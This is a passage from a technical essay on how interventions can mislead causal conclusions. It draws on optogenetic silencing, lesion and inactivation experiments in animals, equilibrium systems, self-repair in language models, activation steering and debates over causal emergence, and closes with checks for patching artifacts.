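Step 4 is needed because A is more likely to have just fired when the whole network is active. Suppose this extra activity raises C's response from 42% to 47% when A is refractory. Step 3 then gives (0.42 − 0.47)/0.8, or about −0.06, as if A slightly inhibited C. If C was already firing 5 percentage points more often in the earlier window, subtracting that difference makes the estimate zero. Lepperød and colleagues' formula also corrects A's own firing in the denominator, which affects the size of an estimate but not whether it is zero. In their three-neuron simulation, the refractory method alone estimated a small negative effect for A, and the correction removed most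 of it.

They also simulated networks of 200 neurons, with five stimulated. When the connections were excitatory, the combined method was generally better than the standard ones at telling connected from unconnected pairs. For inhibitory connections, ordinary regression with the step 4 correction estimated the strengths more accurately. The estimated influence includes indirect routes through other neurons, so a positive result doesn't prove that two neurons share a synapse.

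The method needs a lot of data. Estimates settled only after about a million pulses, or about 14 hours at the simulated average of one every 50 ms. Errors also grew as the light reached a larger share of the neurons, and Lepperød and colleagues don't recommend the method for densely stimulated mammalian cortex. Another problem is that when two neurons are connected, the spike that made the first one refractory may still be influencing the second, in which case the instrument affects the outcome by a path other than the one being measured. The researchers had no recordings with known connections to test the method on, so all the evidence so far comes from simulations.

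### What light-only controls miss

Light can affect an animal that has no light-sensitive protein, because it can warm the tissue and the animal may see it. In a light-only control, researchers shine the same light on animals without the protein, which often carry a harmless fluorescent protein instead. If their behaviour changes as much as that of the experimental animals, silencing probably didn't cause the change. Li and colleagues addressed these problems differently, using laser powers well below those known to heat tissue and adding a flashing lamp so that the mice couldn't tell when the laser came on.

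The control can't reveal side effects that require the protein. Without the protein, the light doesn't silence the target, so the neighbours keep their input and distant neurons don't change their firing. The control also can't detect false connections like the one between A and C, because neither A nor B responds to the light. It would also miss two effects that Li and colleagues observed. GtACR1 briefly excited some neurons at higher light powers, probably through their axons, and pyramidal neurons fired more than usual after the silencing ended. After 4 seconds of light at 1.5 mW, this rebound exceeded 30% of their normal rate.

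Subtracting the light-only result from the main result gives the effect of activating the protein everywhere the light reaches, including downstream effects in the network. This assumes that warmth or visible light affects a silenced brain the same way as an intact one. Comparing trials with and without light in the same animals, as Andrei and colleagues did, rules out the protein's mere presence as the cause of the difference, but it doesn't separate silencing from other effects of the light.

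### Steering one concept and moving others

Changing a single neuron in an artificial network can still be fat-handed, meaning that it affects concepts other than the intended one, because a neuron may carry several concepts. Activation steering can have the same problem, because a direction may also carry several concepts.

Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and later layers measure three concepts by projecting it onto the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Adding any vector in this table to the state raises the first concept by 10.

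| Vector added | First concept | Second concept | Third concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | +10 | +6 | +6 |
| (10, −7.5) | +10 | 0 | +12 |
| (10, −15) | +10 | −6 | +18 |

So "raise the first concept by 10" is as ambiguous as "raise total cholesterol by 10". A researcher who knows about the second concept can choose a vector that leaves it unchanged, but this vector has twice the effect on the third. Only the zero vector leaves both unchanged. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which allows more freedom, but many researchers suspect that they also represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which would make some overlap unavoidable.

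Overlap between concepts may have little effect at ordinary strengths. If a concept normally has a value of 1 and overlaps another by 10%, it adds 0.1 to the other, too little to activate a later unit that responds only above 0.5. Multiplying the first concept's value by 15, as in some of the experiments that Grant and colleagues cite, raises the added amount to 1.5, which activates the unit.

Injecting a concept into a model may also change more than the intended target. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Qwen3-VL-8B reported most of the injections but rarely named the right concept, possibly because the injected vectors also pushed it towards answering "yes". If so, the injection was a fat-handed intervention, since it affected the report by a route other than the one under test.

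Injecting random vectors is roughly equivalent to the light-only control, since it shows what a general disturbance does. Qwen3-VL-8B seldom reported random vectors. But they wouldn't reveal an overlap between the concept vectors and a "yes" direction, because that overlap would be specific to the concept vectors. A more direct test would be to inject the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no". If the model started answering "yes" to those questions too, its reports of injected thoughts would be much weaker evidence that it had noticed anything.

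The result of removing the part of each vector that pushes towards "yes" would be harder to interpret. If the reports stopped, the original vectors might have been fat-handed, or the researcher might have removed the signal the model uses to detect an injection.

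## Brains and networks that adjust to being disturbed

An intervention that directly changes only its target can still mislead, because the rest of the system may respond to the change. In a brain, this response can take days to settle. Silencing an area for an hour may therefore give a different result from destroying it and testing the animal a week later.

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, compared these procedures in rats and songbirds. They chose learned skills that animals retain after permanently losing a particular brain area. If suddenly silencing that area still disrupted the skills, the disruption would be hard to explain by the area's own contribution to them.

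### Lever presses and birdsong

The rats had learned to press a lever twice, usually 700 ms apart, to get water, and each had settled on its own precise sequence of paw movements. In an earlier study, the same laboratory had destroyed the motor cortex of trained rats and found that they still performed their sequences when first tested 5 to 10 days later.

Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five rats trained to perform a sequence of presses. The rats' success rate dropped sharply, and their paw movements lost their usual form. Two rats that received larger volumes made only a few single presses and earned no rewards. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of the rat that had received the weakest solution. Ten days after the operation, it performed the sequence as it had before.

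The drug probably reached no more tissue than the lesions destroyed. The lesions destroyed more than 23 cubic millimetres, while earlier experiments using ten times the volume of a weaker solution had affected about 4 to 14 cubic millimetres. Exciting the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill in five other rats, even though the same light caused no visible movement when they were resting.

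In zebra finches, the researchers targeted Nif, an area that excites HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides started singing again two days later, and their songs were close to the originals. But five other birds that received the drug muscimol in Nif sang within about 20 minutes, and their songs were something like the babbling of young birds. Adult birds without HVC sing in a similar way. The same dose injected above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug probably hadn't leaked into HVC.

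Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side, to see what happened in the first hours after a lesion. They analysed the four birds that had lost more than 80% of Nif on that side. HVC's background activity fell immediately, then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. Their songs were back to normal by the second day. By the third day, HVC's activity during song differed from its pattern before the lesion by no more than normal recording drift. Across birds, larger lesions changed HVC's activity more.

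### Disturbance or compensation

An animal may fail at a skill when a brain area is suddenly silenced, yet succeed after the same area is lesioned. One possible explanation is that another circuit performs the skill but needs steady input from the silenced area, so sudden silencing disrupts it. Another is that the silenced area normally performs the skill, and a different circuit takes over after a lesion. Neuroscientists have usually favoured the second explanation, which makes brief silencing seem the better test because it gives the brain less time to compensate.

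Otchy and colleagues' results favour disturbance over relearning. The rats had no access to the task between the lesion and the test, so they couldn't have relearned it, and they returned to their own original movements. The birds with lesions on both sides also sang their old songs again without any practice. The birds with one-sided lesions did sing while they recovered, but the timing of their HVC activity recovered mostly overnight.

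Otchy and colleagues simulated how such a recovery could work. They modelled HVC as a chain of 80 groups of neurons, each exciting the next, with extra input from Nif. Without that input, many neurons failed to reach their firing threshold, so activity travelled more slowly and often stopped early. The chain worked again after the model gradually lowered each neuron's threshold to restore its usual firing rate, a process called homeostatic regulation. Real birds also sang more slowly and broke off more songs after the lesion, then recovered. The simulation doesn't rule out other mechanisms, and the researchers couldn't run the equivalent test in rats because nobody had identified the circuits that produce the lever presses.

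On this account, Nif is like unit A in the earlier ablation example. Setting A to zero stopped Y = max(0, A + B − 10) from responding to x, although A carried no information about x. If Y's threshold then fell from 10 to 0, Y would respond to x again without A. Otchy and colleagues call an area "permissive" if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and "instructive" if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour can't get elsewhere. An area can be permissive for one behaviour and instructive for another. For instance, rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever task, but not to perform it afterwards.

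Sudden changes to Nif's signals don't always ruin the song, however. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025), researchers shone light for 200 ms on the endings of Nif's axons in HVC while four birds sang. They found no significant effect on the accuracy of the targeted part of the song, although the same kind of stimulation changed HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds. A brief change at the axon endings may be much milder than silencing all of Nif.

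Compensation is the better explanation in some other cases. In monkeys, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements, and each connects directly to the brainstem circuits that produce them. According to *Methods matter*, a review of techniques for disabling brain areas, destroying either area impairs these movements only temporarily, but destroying both impairs them persistently. Each area can therefore compensate for the loss of the other. An experimenter who destroyed only one and waited for the animal to recover could wrongly conclude that it had no part in eye movements.

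The recovery of a behavior also doesn't show that the brain has returned to its former state. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently silenced a large fraction of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the originals. Even then, individual HVC neurons fired less than normal when the birds weren't singing. The recovered song came from an altered circuit, so it is weak evidence about what the silenced neurons contributed.

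Wolff and Ölveczky, who both worked on the rat and songbird study, warn in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* (2018) that these experiments can be hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network. Comparing a brief manipulation with a permanent one can show that their results conflict, but separating disturbance from compensation takes further evidence, such as recordings from the dependent circuit, a second lesion or control over the animal's practice.

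### Silencing an area, keeping it silent, then letting it return

Another approach is to make a long-lasting silencing reversible. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, a preprint, did this in the primary visual cortex (V1) of 13 mice that had learned to lick when they saw a faint pattern. The experiment had three stages:

1. For six days, light silenced V1 on a third of the trials.
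2. For the next six days, the light stayed on for the whole of each session, which lasted about an hour.
3. The light then went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials.

The mice did badly on the silenced trials in the first stage but recovered much of their performance in the second, as both explanations predict. If V1 were permissive and the circuits that depend on it had adjusted to its absence, occasional silencing should have done little harm in the third stage, but the impairment returned. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the mice's default source of information for this task, and that they use another route only when V1 is unavailable for long enough.

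This conclusion depends on how quickly any adjustment wears off. On the day of the switch from the second stage to the third, the mice did worse with the light on than with it off. But they did not do significantly worse with the light on than they had under continuous light earlier that day (p = 0.18). That difference became significant only the next day, by which time a dependent circuit could have returned to its old state. Quintana and colleagues reply that the circuit should then also have returned to its old state between sessions of the second stage, so the mice should have started each of those sessions badly. They found no sign of this. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on finding no difference in 13 animals.

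The silencing was also incomplete. In separate recordings, continuous light reduced V1's activity by about 76%, so the mice may have learned to use the remaining activity rather than a different brain area.

Permanent lesions would not have settled the question. Seven mice that lost V1 recovered much, but not all, of their ability within ten days. On the lesioned side, they also had far fewer neurons in the part of the thalamus that sends input to V1. The lasting impairment could have come from the loss of V1 or from this secondary damage.

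### Conflicting results from auditory cortex

*What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) reviews experiments on the auditory cortex, where results vary widely. In rodents, permanent lesions did not impair sound detection, while temporary silencing impaired it mildly in some studies and severely in others. Lesions had little or no effect on telling frequencies apart, but temporary silencing again caused mild to severe impairment.

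Disturbance could explain this pattern, but a simple version of that explanation doesn't fit a study, described by Quintana and colleagues, of mice trained to tell pure tones apart. The mice recovered within a few hours of losing their auditory cortex, but not while light silenced it for just as long. If circuits that depend on this area only needed time to adjust, the mice should have recovered in both cases. Lesions may trigger compensation that silencing doesn't. Slonina and colleagues suggest that silencing may instead leave some activity in the area, which other areas still respond to as if it were a valid signal, even though it carries no information about the sound. A lesion removes that activity altogether.

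The results also depend on the species and the task. Rodents can still locate sounds after losing their auditory cortex, while carnivores and primates are severely impaired. The task matters because an animal may solve it in a way the experimenter didn't intend. An animal that must tell a rising tone from a falling one has to follow the change over time if the two sweeps cover exactly the same frequencies. If they overlap only partly, it can listen for a frequency that occurs at the start or end of just one of them. Losing the auditory cortex severely impairs performance when the frequencies are the same, but only mildly when they partly overlap.

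Animals may also change strategy because of the silencing. If researchers reward correct answers on silenced trials, the feedback can teach the animal another way to solve the task. Rewarding those trials at random or not at all teaches it less about the task, but the animal may start to treat them differently if it notices the light or the cooling of its brain.

De, El-Shamayleh and Horwitz (2020), in *Fast and reversible neural inactivation in macaque cortex by optogenetic stimulation*, argue that researchers can avoid this problem by restoring normal activity before the animal has time to adapt. They silenced V1 in two monkeys on only some trials. The monkeys' ability to detect a pattern was still just as impaired after about 1,000 trials, or roughly 50 minutes. In an earlier study of a different visual area, the effect of silencing faded over tens of minutes. The monkeys' steady impairment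 fits the results in mice, which recovered only when V1 was silent throughout the session.

Brief silencing doesn't always prevent compensation, though. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues used light to silence cells in the hippocampus, an area involved in memory for places. The silenced cells, about 6% of the main cells in one region, had been active in the place where mice received cocaine. Other cells that had been quiet immediately became active, and the mice later lost their preference for the place. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of silencing some cells and activating others. Silencing alone might have had a different effect.

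### A bathtub at equilibrium

Feedback creates a related problem for causal graphs. Suppose water flows into a bathtub at a rate of 2 and drains out at a rate equal to the depth:

change in depth per unit of time = inflow − outflow

outflow = depth.

If the depth is below 2, more water enters than leaves and the level rises. If it is above 2, the level falls. The bath therefore settles at a depth of 2, with an outflow of 2.

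A researcher who sees the bath only after it has settled can describe it with two equations. Outflow equals inflow, since otherwise the level would still be changing, and depth equals outflow. Given the inflow, the first equation gives the outflow and the second then gives the depth, which suggests the causal graph inflow → outflow → depth. The graph correctly predicts that raising the inflow to 4 will raise both the outflow and the depth to 4.

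Suppose someone holds the depth at 3 by adding water whenever the level drops. Under Pearl's rule, setting the depth replaces its equation and leaves the others unchanged, so the graph predicts that outflow will stay at 2. But the outflow is actually 3, because water drains at a rate equal to the depth.

The graph fails because it treats "outflow equals inflow" as a separate mechanism, when the flows match only because the depth can rise or fall until they do. Holding the depth fixed prevents that. The correct procedure is to intervene in the original equations, by replacing the equation for the change in depth, and then let the system settle.

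Denver Dash's *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (2005) treats this problem in general. Dash compares intervening on a system before it settles with waiting until it settles, deriving a new causal graph, and then intervening on that graph. The two orders sometimes give the same answer, as they do here for a change in inflow, but not always. When they differ, intervening first gives the correct result under the usual meaning of an intervention on a changing system. A graph learned from data on a settled system can therefore fit the observations and still wrongly predict the effects of interventions.

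The bathtub also shows how a sudden effect can disappear. If something blocks half the drain, outflow becomes half the depth.

| Change | Depth | Outflow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Depth held at 3, predicted by the equilibrium graph | 3 | 2 |
| Depth held at 3, actual result | 3 | 3 |
| Drain half blocked, immediately afterwards | 2 | 1 |
| Drain half blocked, after the level settles | 4 | 2 |

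Blocking the drain briefly halves the outflow. Someone who blocks it permanently and measures the outflow later will find it unchanged, and may conclude that the drain has no influence on it. Both measurements are correct for when they were made. The songbird results fit the same pattern if HVC adjusts its excitability, much as the depth of the bath changes. In both cases the output returns to normal while something inside the system stays different, so a researcher who measures only the output will miss the adjustment.

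### Self-repair in language models

A language model can compensate for an ablation within a single run, because the ablation changes the input to later components. The backup name mover heads in the IOI circuit were an early example of this self-repair. The model can't recover over hours or days as a bird does, because its weights don't change while researchers test it.

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect with how far the answer's logit falls when they ablate the head. The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to the logit, with every other component's output left as it was. If the direct effect is 1 and the logit falls by only 0.6, later changes have restored 40% of the direct effect.

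Thomas McGrath and colleagues described self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they ablated a whole attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less after an ablation. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected in GPT-2 small, can't be the only cause of self-repair, because this model was trained without it.

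In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda extended this work by ablating individual heads in several model families, on general text instead of one narrow task. Self-repair was common but usually incomplete. It varied greatly between prompts, and on some it restored more than the head had originally contributed.

They identified two mechanisms. One is the normalisation step before the logits, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size and could restore up to about 30% of a head's direct effect. For example, suppose the stream is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the answer's score is the first number divided by the length, or 3/5 = 0.6. One head supplies 1 of the 3. Removing it would lower the score to 2/5 = 0.4 if the length stayed at 5. But the length of the new stream, (2, 4), is about 4.47, so the score is about 0.447. Rescaling has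 restored nearly a quarter of the lost 0.2, although no other component has changed its output.

The other mechanism involves a small number of neurons in later MLPs, some of which normally cancel part of what a head writes to the residual stream. When the head is removed, they have less to cancel, so the answer's score falls by less than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

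Anti-erasure and a true backup can look similar in an ablation experiment, but with a backup, the ablation can miss what a component contributes in the intact network. Suppose a head adds 2 to the right answer's score and a later neuron subtracts half of whatever the head adds. The score is 1 in the intact network and 0 without the head. The ablation measures an effect of 1, which is the head's correct net contribution, because the neuron also subtracts 1 in the intact network. If the neuron is instead a backup that adds 2 only when the head is missing, the score is 2 with or without the head. The ablation then measures no effect, although the head supplies the entire score in the intact network.

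If researchers use the second result to judge what the head normally does, the missing effect is an intervention artifact that makes the head seem less important than it is. The error in rats was the opposite, because sudden silencing made the motor cortex seem more important to the skill than it was.

More recent results from Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that true backups account for only part of the self-repair in GPT-2 small. Researchers don't know why self-repair arises in training. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that each layer refines the prediction it receives from earlier layers. Later layers would then correct a prediction that an ablation had made worse just as they correct any other poor prediction, without having learned anything specific about missing heads.

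## Measures that depend on which interventions are averaged

Some researchers measure the causal structure of a whole system with a single number, which they get by setting the system to many different states, one at a time, and averaging the effects. The number depends on how often they set each state, and changing those frequencies can change which of two descriptions of the same system scores higher.

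### Effective information

Suppose a system has n possible states, and a table gives the probability of each next state from each current one. To calculate the system's effective information, a researcher sets it to each of the n states equally often. The effective information is then

EI = H(E) − H(E | C),

where C is the state the researcher sets and E is the state that follows. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. H(E) is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who doesn't know which state the researcher set, and H(E | C) is the average uncertainty for someone who does. The difference is the mutual information between C and E.

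If each of four states leads to a different next state, effective information is 2 bits, the maximum for four states. If the next state is always random, or always the same, effective information is zero.

According to *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026), the measure comes from early work on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. Setting every state equally often has the same advantage as a randomised trial, because the result depends on how the system responds and not on which states it visits. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) points out that nobody has to carry out the interventions if the table is already known. But recordings of the unperturbed system can't supply the whole table if some states never occur.

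### A coarse description with a higher score

In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued that a coarse description of a system can have more effective information than a fine one, and called this causal emergence. The claim is surprising because the fine description fully determines the coarse one.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives an example with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, the system moves at random to one of those three. In state 4, it stays there. If a researcher sets all four equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so H(E) is 2 bits. On three-quarters of the trials, the researcher sets one of the first three states, which leaves log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, of uncertainty. H(E | C) is therefore 1.189 bits, and effective information is the difference, 0.811 bits.

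States 1 to 3 now form group A, and state 4 forms group B. Each group always leads to itself. Setting the two groups equally often gives 1 bit, since H(E) is 1 and no uncertainty remains once we know which group the researcher set.

Hoel's rule for setting a group is to set each of its members equally often. Setting A and B equally often therefore means setting states 1, 2 and 3 one-sixth of the time each and state 4 half the time. If we use those proportions for the fine description too, H(E) is 1.792 bits and H(E | C) is 0.792 bits, so the fine description also gives 1 bit.

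| How often the researcher sets states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Information in the four-state description | Information in the two-group description |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the top left entry with the bottom right one. Within each row, the interventions are the same and the two descriptions carry equal information. The whole gain therefore comes from setting state 4 half the time instead of a quarter of the time.

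More generally, grouping states can discard information about causes and effects but can't add any, so whenever grouping raises effective information, the increase must come from changing how often each state is set. The increase can be very large. If 999 states move at random among themselves and one stays put, setting all 1,000 equally often gives about 0.01 bits, because the researcher rarely sets the one state that behaves differently. Setting the two groups equally often gives 1 bit.

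Hoel acknowledges that choosing a coarse model "warps" the distribution of interventions, and he compares the result to channel capacity in information theory. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry when the sender uses the possible signals in the best proportions. In his view, a system has a similar causal capacity, and sometimes only a coarse description reaches it. But in the four-state system, the fine description also reaches the capacity of 1 bit when the researcher sets the states in the right proportions.

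He also considers the objection that the experimenter imposes causal emergence on the system, and answers that nature may drive some systems with inputs in the same proportions. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, reply that whether nature does so is an empirical question about each system. Until someone answers it, the theory describes potential causal emergence, which concerns what a system could do rather than what it does.

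### Grouping states with different effects

Eberhardt and Lee's main objections concern the coarse descriptions that the theory recommends. One is that maximising effective information can group states that do different things. A small example shows how:

- State 1 leads to state 1 or state 2, with a probability of 50% each.
- State 2 leads to state 1 or state 2, with a probability of 40% each, and to state 3 with a probability of 20%.
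- State 3 always leads to itself.

Setting the three states equally often gives 0.730 bits of effective information. Grouping states 1 and 2 raises this to 0.758 bits, so by Hoel's criterion the coarse description is better. In that description, setting the group has a 10% chance of leading to state 3, but the true probability is 0% from state 1 and 20% from state 2. Setting the group is an ambiguous manipulation, like raising total cholesterol, because its effect depends on which state is set.

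If the researcher sets the three states in the proportions that the coarse interventions imply (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), the fine description gives 0.812 bits. Grouping therefore lost information, and the change in proportions hid the loss. Eberhardt and Lee found three-state systems in which the grouped states differed about twice as much as these do.

They also question why an intervention on a group should be an average at all. Under Hoel's rule, setting a room to a certain temperature means averaging over every arrangement of gas particles with the right mean energy, including extremely uneven ones. Someone who adjusts a thermostat produces one arrangement, probably close to the room's current state.

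A defender of the average could say that it represents our ignorance of which fine-grained state we have produced. Eberhardt and Lee answer that an investigator who knew more could then justifiably use other proportions. That would leave a set of acceptable coarse-grained descriptions instead of one that emerges from the system.

They suggest allowing grouped states to differ slightly in their effects, since requiring identical effects would rule out most useful descriptions. They also suggest coarsening causes and effects separately. A goalkeeper who only needs to know whether a penalty will go left or right can use a rough description of the kick, but predicting exactly where the ball will land requires a precise one. Hoel's theory, by contrast, applies the same grouping to causes and effects.

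### One step or two

The other main objection concerns time. Suppose a system in state 1 or 2 has an 80% chance of staying there at each step and otherwise switches to the other, while a system in state 3 always stays there. Over one step, the three-state description has 1.104 bits of effective information. Grouping states 1 and 2 gives 1 bit, so the three-state description scores higher.

If the system starts in state 1 or 2, it is in the same state two steps later 68% of the time. Over two steps, the three-state description gives 0.982 bits, while the two-group description still gives 1 bit. A researcher who records every step would therefore keep three states, while one who records every second step would group two of them. Eberhardt and Lee show that, for most systems, the result depends on whether states are grouped before or after time steps are skipped. They conclude that the coarse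 description partly reflects the investigator's choice of measurement interval.

The difference between states 1 and 2 fades over longer intervals, which could justify a coarser description, but after two steps it hasn't faded enough to explain the switch. With the proportions that the coarse interventions imply, the fine description gives 1.048 bits, still more than the coarse one.

Later researchers have tried to prevent excessive grouping. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes versions of the theory that also require the coarse state to predict the fine state to a set accuracy.

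### Other measures and other proportions

One reply is that causal emergence doesn't depend on effective information. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) examined a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology and other fields. They found that nearly all combine sufficiency and necessity, or close variants of them. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect when the cause occurs. Its necessity is one minus the probability of the effect when some other cause occurs instead.

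Necessity depends on how likely the alternatives are, so these measures also need a distribution of interventions. Comolatti and Hoel compared three:

- The observed distribution sets each state as often as the system visits it over the long run. A system that always settles into one state then seems to have no causal structure.
- The uniform distribution sets every state equally often, however far-fetched. If a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, the Queen of England's failure to water it counts just as much.
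- A local distribution sets only states close to the current one. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, the published version, concede that this leaves open how close is close enough.

Comolatti and Hoel's test system had 16 states in two groups of eight and always jumped from one group to the other. They varied how predictable the exact state was. With all three distributions, every measure scored the coarse description higher in some conditions, except average effective information under the observed distribution, which is ordinary mutual information. *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, by Scott Aaronson, had raised this point against the theory, according to Comolatti and Hoel. They reply that mutual information isn't a measure of causation, because in a ring of gates that copy one another, it depends on how varied the starting states are, even though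 every gate determines the next.

This evidence comes from a system whose coarse description is perfectly predictable whatever happens at the finer scale, which favours high coarse scores. But the four-state system supports part of the reply. Here the measure is sufficiency plus necessity minus one, based on the work of the philosopher Ellery Eells, and the proportions stay at 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 throughout.

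| Causes | Effects | Average sufficiency | Average necessity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | Four states | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.6 |
| Four states | Two groups | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two groups | Two groups | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score rises although the interventions stay the same, so this gain isn't an artifact of the proportions. Half of the gain comes from describing the effect more coarsely. From state 1, the system reaches each state in group A only a third of the time, but it always reaches one of them. The other half comes from grouping the causes. The system must start in group A to reach group A, but it doesn't have to start in state 1, because states 2 and 3 also lead there.

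The second half is the better case for coarse causes. Hoel makes a similar argument about a thermostat, whose reading depends on the room's temperature but not on any exact arrangement of particles. The first half is harder to count as extra causation, because predicting a group is easier than predicting a state.

### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts that a theory of emergence shouldn't rely on a uniform distribution. His revised theory scores each description by sufficiency and necessity, or by an entropy-based version of them. The entropy-based version equals the information in bits divided by log₂ n, the maximum for n states.

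He applies the theory to eight states in two groups of four, where the system moves at random within the group it starts in. Because the groups are the same size, setting each group equally often also sets each state equally often. Effective information is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two groups, so the original theory finds no causal emergence. The published version, *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026), treats this as a case that the original theory missed, and confirms that effective information rises only when the proportions change.

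The revised score rises from 1/3 to 1 because it divides 1 bit by a maximum that falls from 3 bits to 1. In the four-state system with matched proportions, it rises from 0.5 to 1 for the same reason. The coarse description carries no more information than the fine one, but it comes closer to the maximum for its size.

Hoel still recommends a uniform distribution at each scale, though he no longer requires it. He argues that otherwise we would have to weight the positions of a light switch by the number of atoms involved. This is a good reason to choose interventions that suit the question, and someone testing a switch would turn it on and off about equally often. But it doesn't justify comparing that result with one from a fine-grained description whose states were tested in different proportions.

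The revised theory deals better with Eberhardt and Lee's objections about grouping and time. Hoel discards coarse descriptions whose behaviour over time doesn't match that of the fine description. A strict version of this check would reject the group in which one member had a 0% chance of reaching state 3 and another had a 20% chance.

Hoel also now credits each scale with what it adds to the score, rather than selecting one best scale. He does this along a path from the finest description to the coarsest useful one. In the example with 80% persistence, the fine description would get 0.70 and the coarse one the remaining 0.30. Over two steps, the shares would be 0.62 and 0.38, so doubling the interval changes them without suddenly eliminating a state. The result depends on which path the researcher follows, and Hoel hasn't yet found a way to combine all the possible paths.

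### Setting every state and cutting with noise

Tononi's integrated information theory uses imposed states for a different purpose, to assess consciousness. In this theory, consciousness depends on how much causal power a system as a whole has over itself, beyond that of its parts. The calculation starts from a table of what follows when the system is set to each of its possible states, and treats those states as equally likely.

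To measure integration, researchers divide the system into parts and cut the connections between them in the model. A cut replaces the signal with noise, not zero, so the receiving unit gets each possible value equally often, whatever the sender does. The researchers compare the probabilities of past and future states with and without the cut, repeat this for different ways of dividing the system, and use the division that makes the least difference.

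Suppose two units, A and B, copy each other at every step and both are off. They will stay off, so recording them would give zero bits of mutual information between successive states. Setting all four combinations of on and off equally often gives 2 bits. If the connection from B to A is cut and its signal replaced with noise, A switches on half the time, even though the connection has only ever carried "off". Fixing the signal at "off" would have changed nothing, so the result depends on the replacement value, as it does in an ablation.

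Defenders of the theory say that causal power concerns what a system could do. A would switch on if B did, and this is true even if B never does. On this view, silent neurons can contribute to consciousness, but only if they are able to fire. Hoel notes that the theory also justifies the uniform distribution from the system's own "intrinsic perspective", but that this argument depends on accepting the theory's postulates about consciousness.

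The objection is that some of the imposed states never occur, so the measure may count effects that play no part in the system's operation. Comolatti and Hoel argue that a uniform distribution is reasonable once a model includes only relevant parts, such as connected gates or neurons. But some combinations of values can be impossible even among relevant parts. In the network with A = x, B = 1 − x and Y = max(0, A + B − 1), A and B are never both 1. Setting all four combinations of A and B equally often gives 0.811 bits about Y, entirely because they include A = B = 1. Setting only the two combinations that ordinary inputs produce gives zero bits.

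A local distribution doesn't avoid the problem here. Changing A alone from the ordinary state A = 0, B = 1 produces the impossible combination. If a researcher sets the original state and its two nearest neighbours equally often, the result is 0.918 bits, which is higher than under the uniform distribution.

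## Checks that separate the system's effects from the method's

No single check detects every intervention artifact. In Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron network, the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 works through a dormant neuron, yet it would pass three checks: a comparison with whole-state patching, a limit on how far the state moves, and a comparison of noising with denoising. Researchers therefore need to use several checks and know which errors each one misses.

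### A reference at the same place

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect beside the effect of whole-state patching at the same place. Whole-state patching learns nothing, so a training objective can't inflate it. Their check has three steps:

1. Measure the whole-state effect at the place in its best context, with a confidence interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the interval for this ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
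3. If the learned effect is clearly above zero but the whole-state effect isn't, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

In every case, they also repeat the learned patch with all later attention weights frozen at their base-run values.

The "best context" in step 1 means patching the place either alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever gives it the larger effect. The choice is based on the training pairs, and the reported number comes from separate test pairs.

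The word "cherished" at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one cell from the film-review example, shows how the steps work. In units of the total effect T, the whole-state effect is about 0.09 for the word alone and 0.102 in its best context (interval 0.093 to 0.110). The DAS direction has an effect of 0.86, which is 8.5 times the best-context effect (interval 7.8 to 9.3), so step 2 attributes about 0.76 T to the direction that training chose. Freezing attention lowers the learned effect by 89%, from 0.86 to 0.09. The network does carry some information about the reviewer's opinion through this word, since 0.102 is clearly above zero, but reporting 0.86 as the word's contribution would overstate it more than eightfold.

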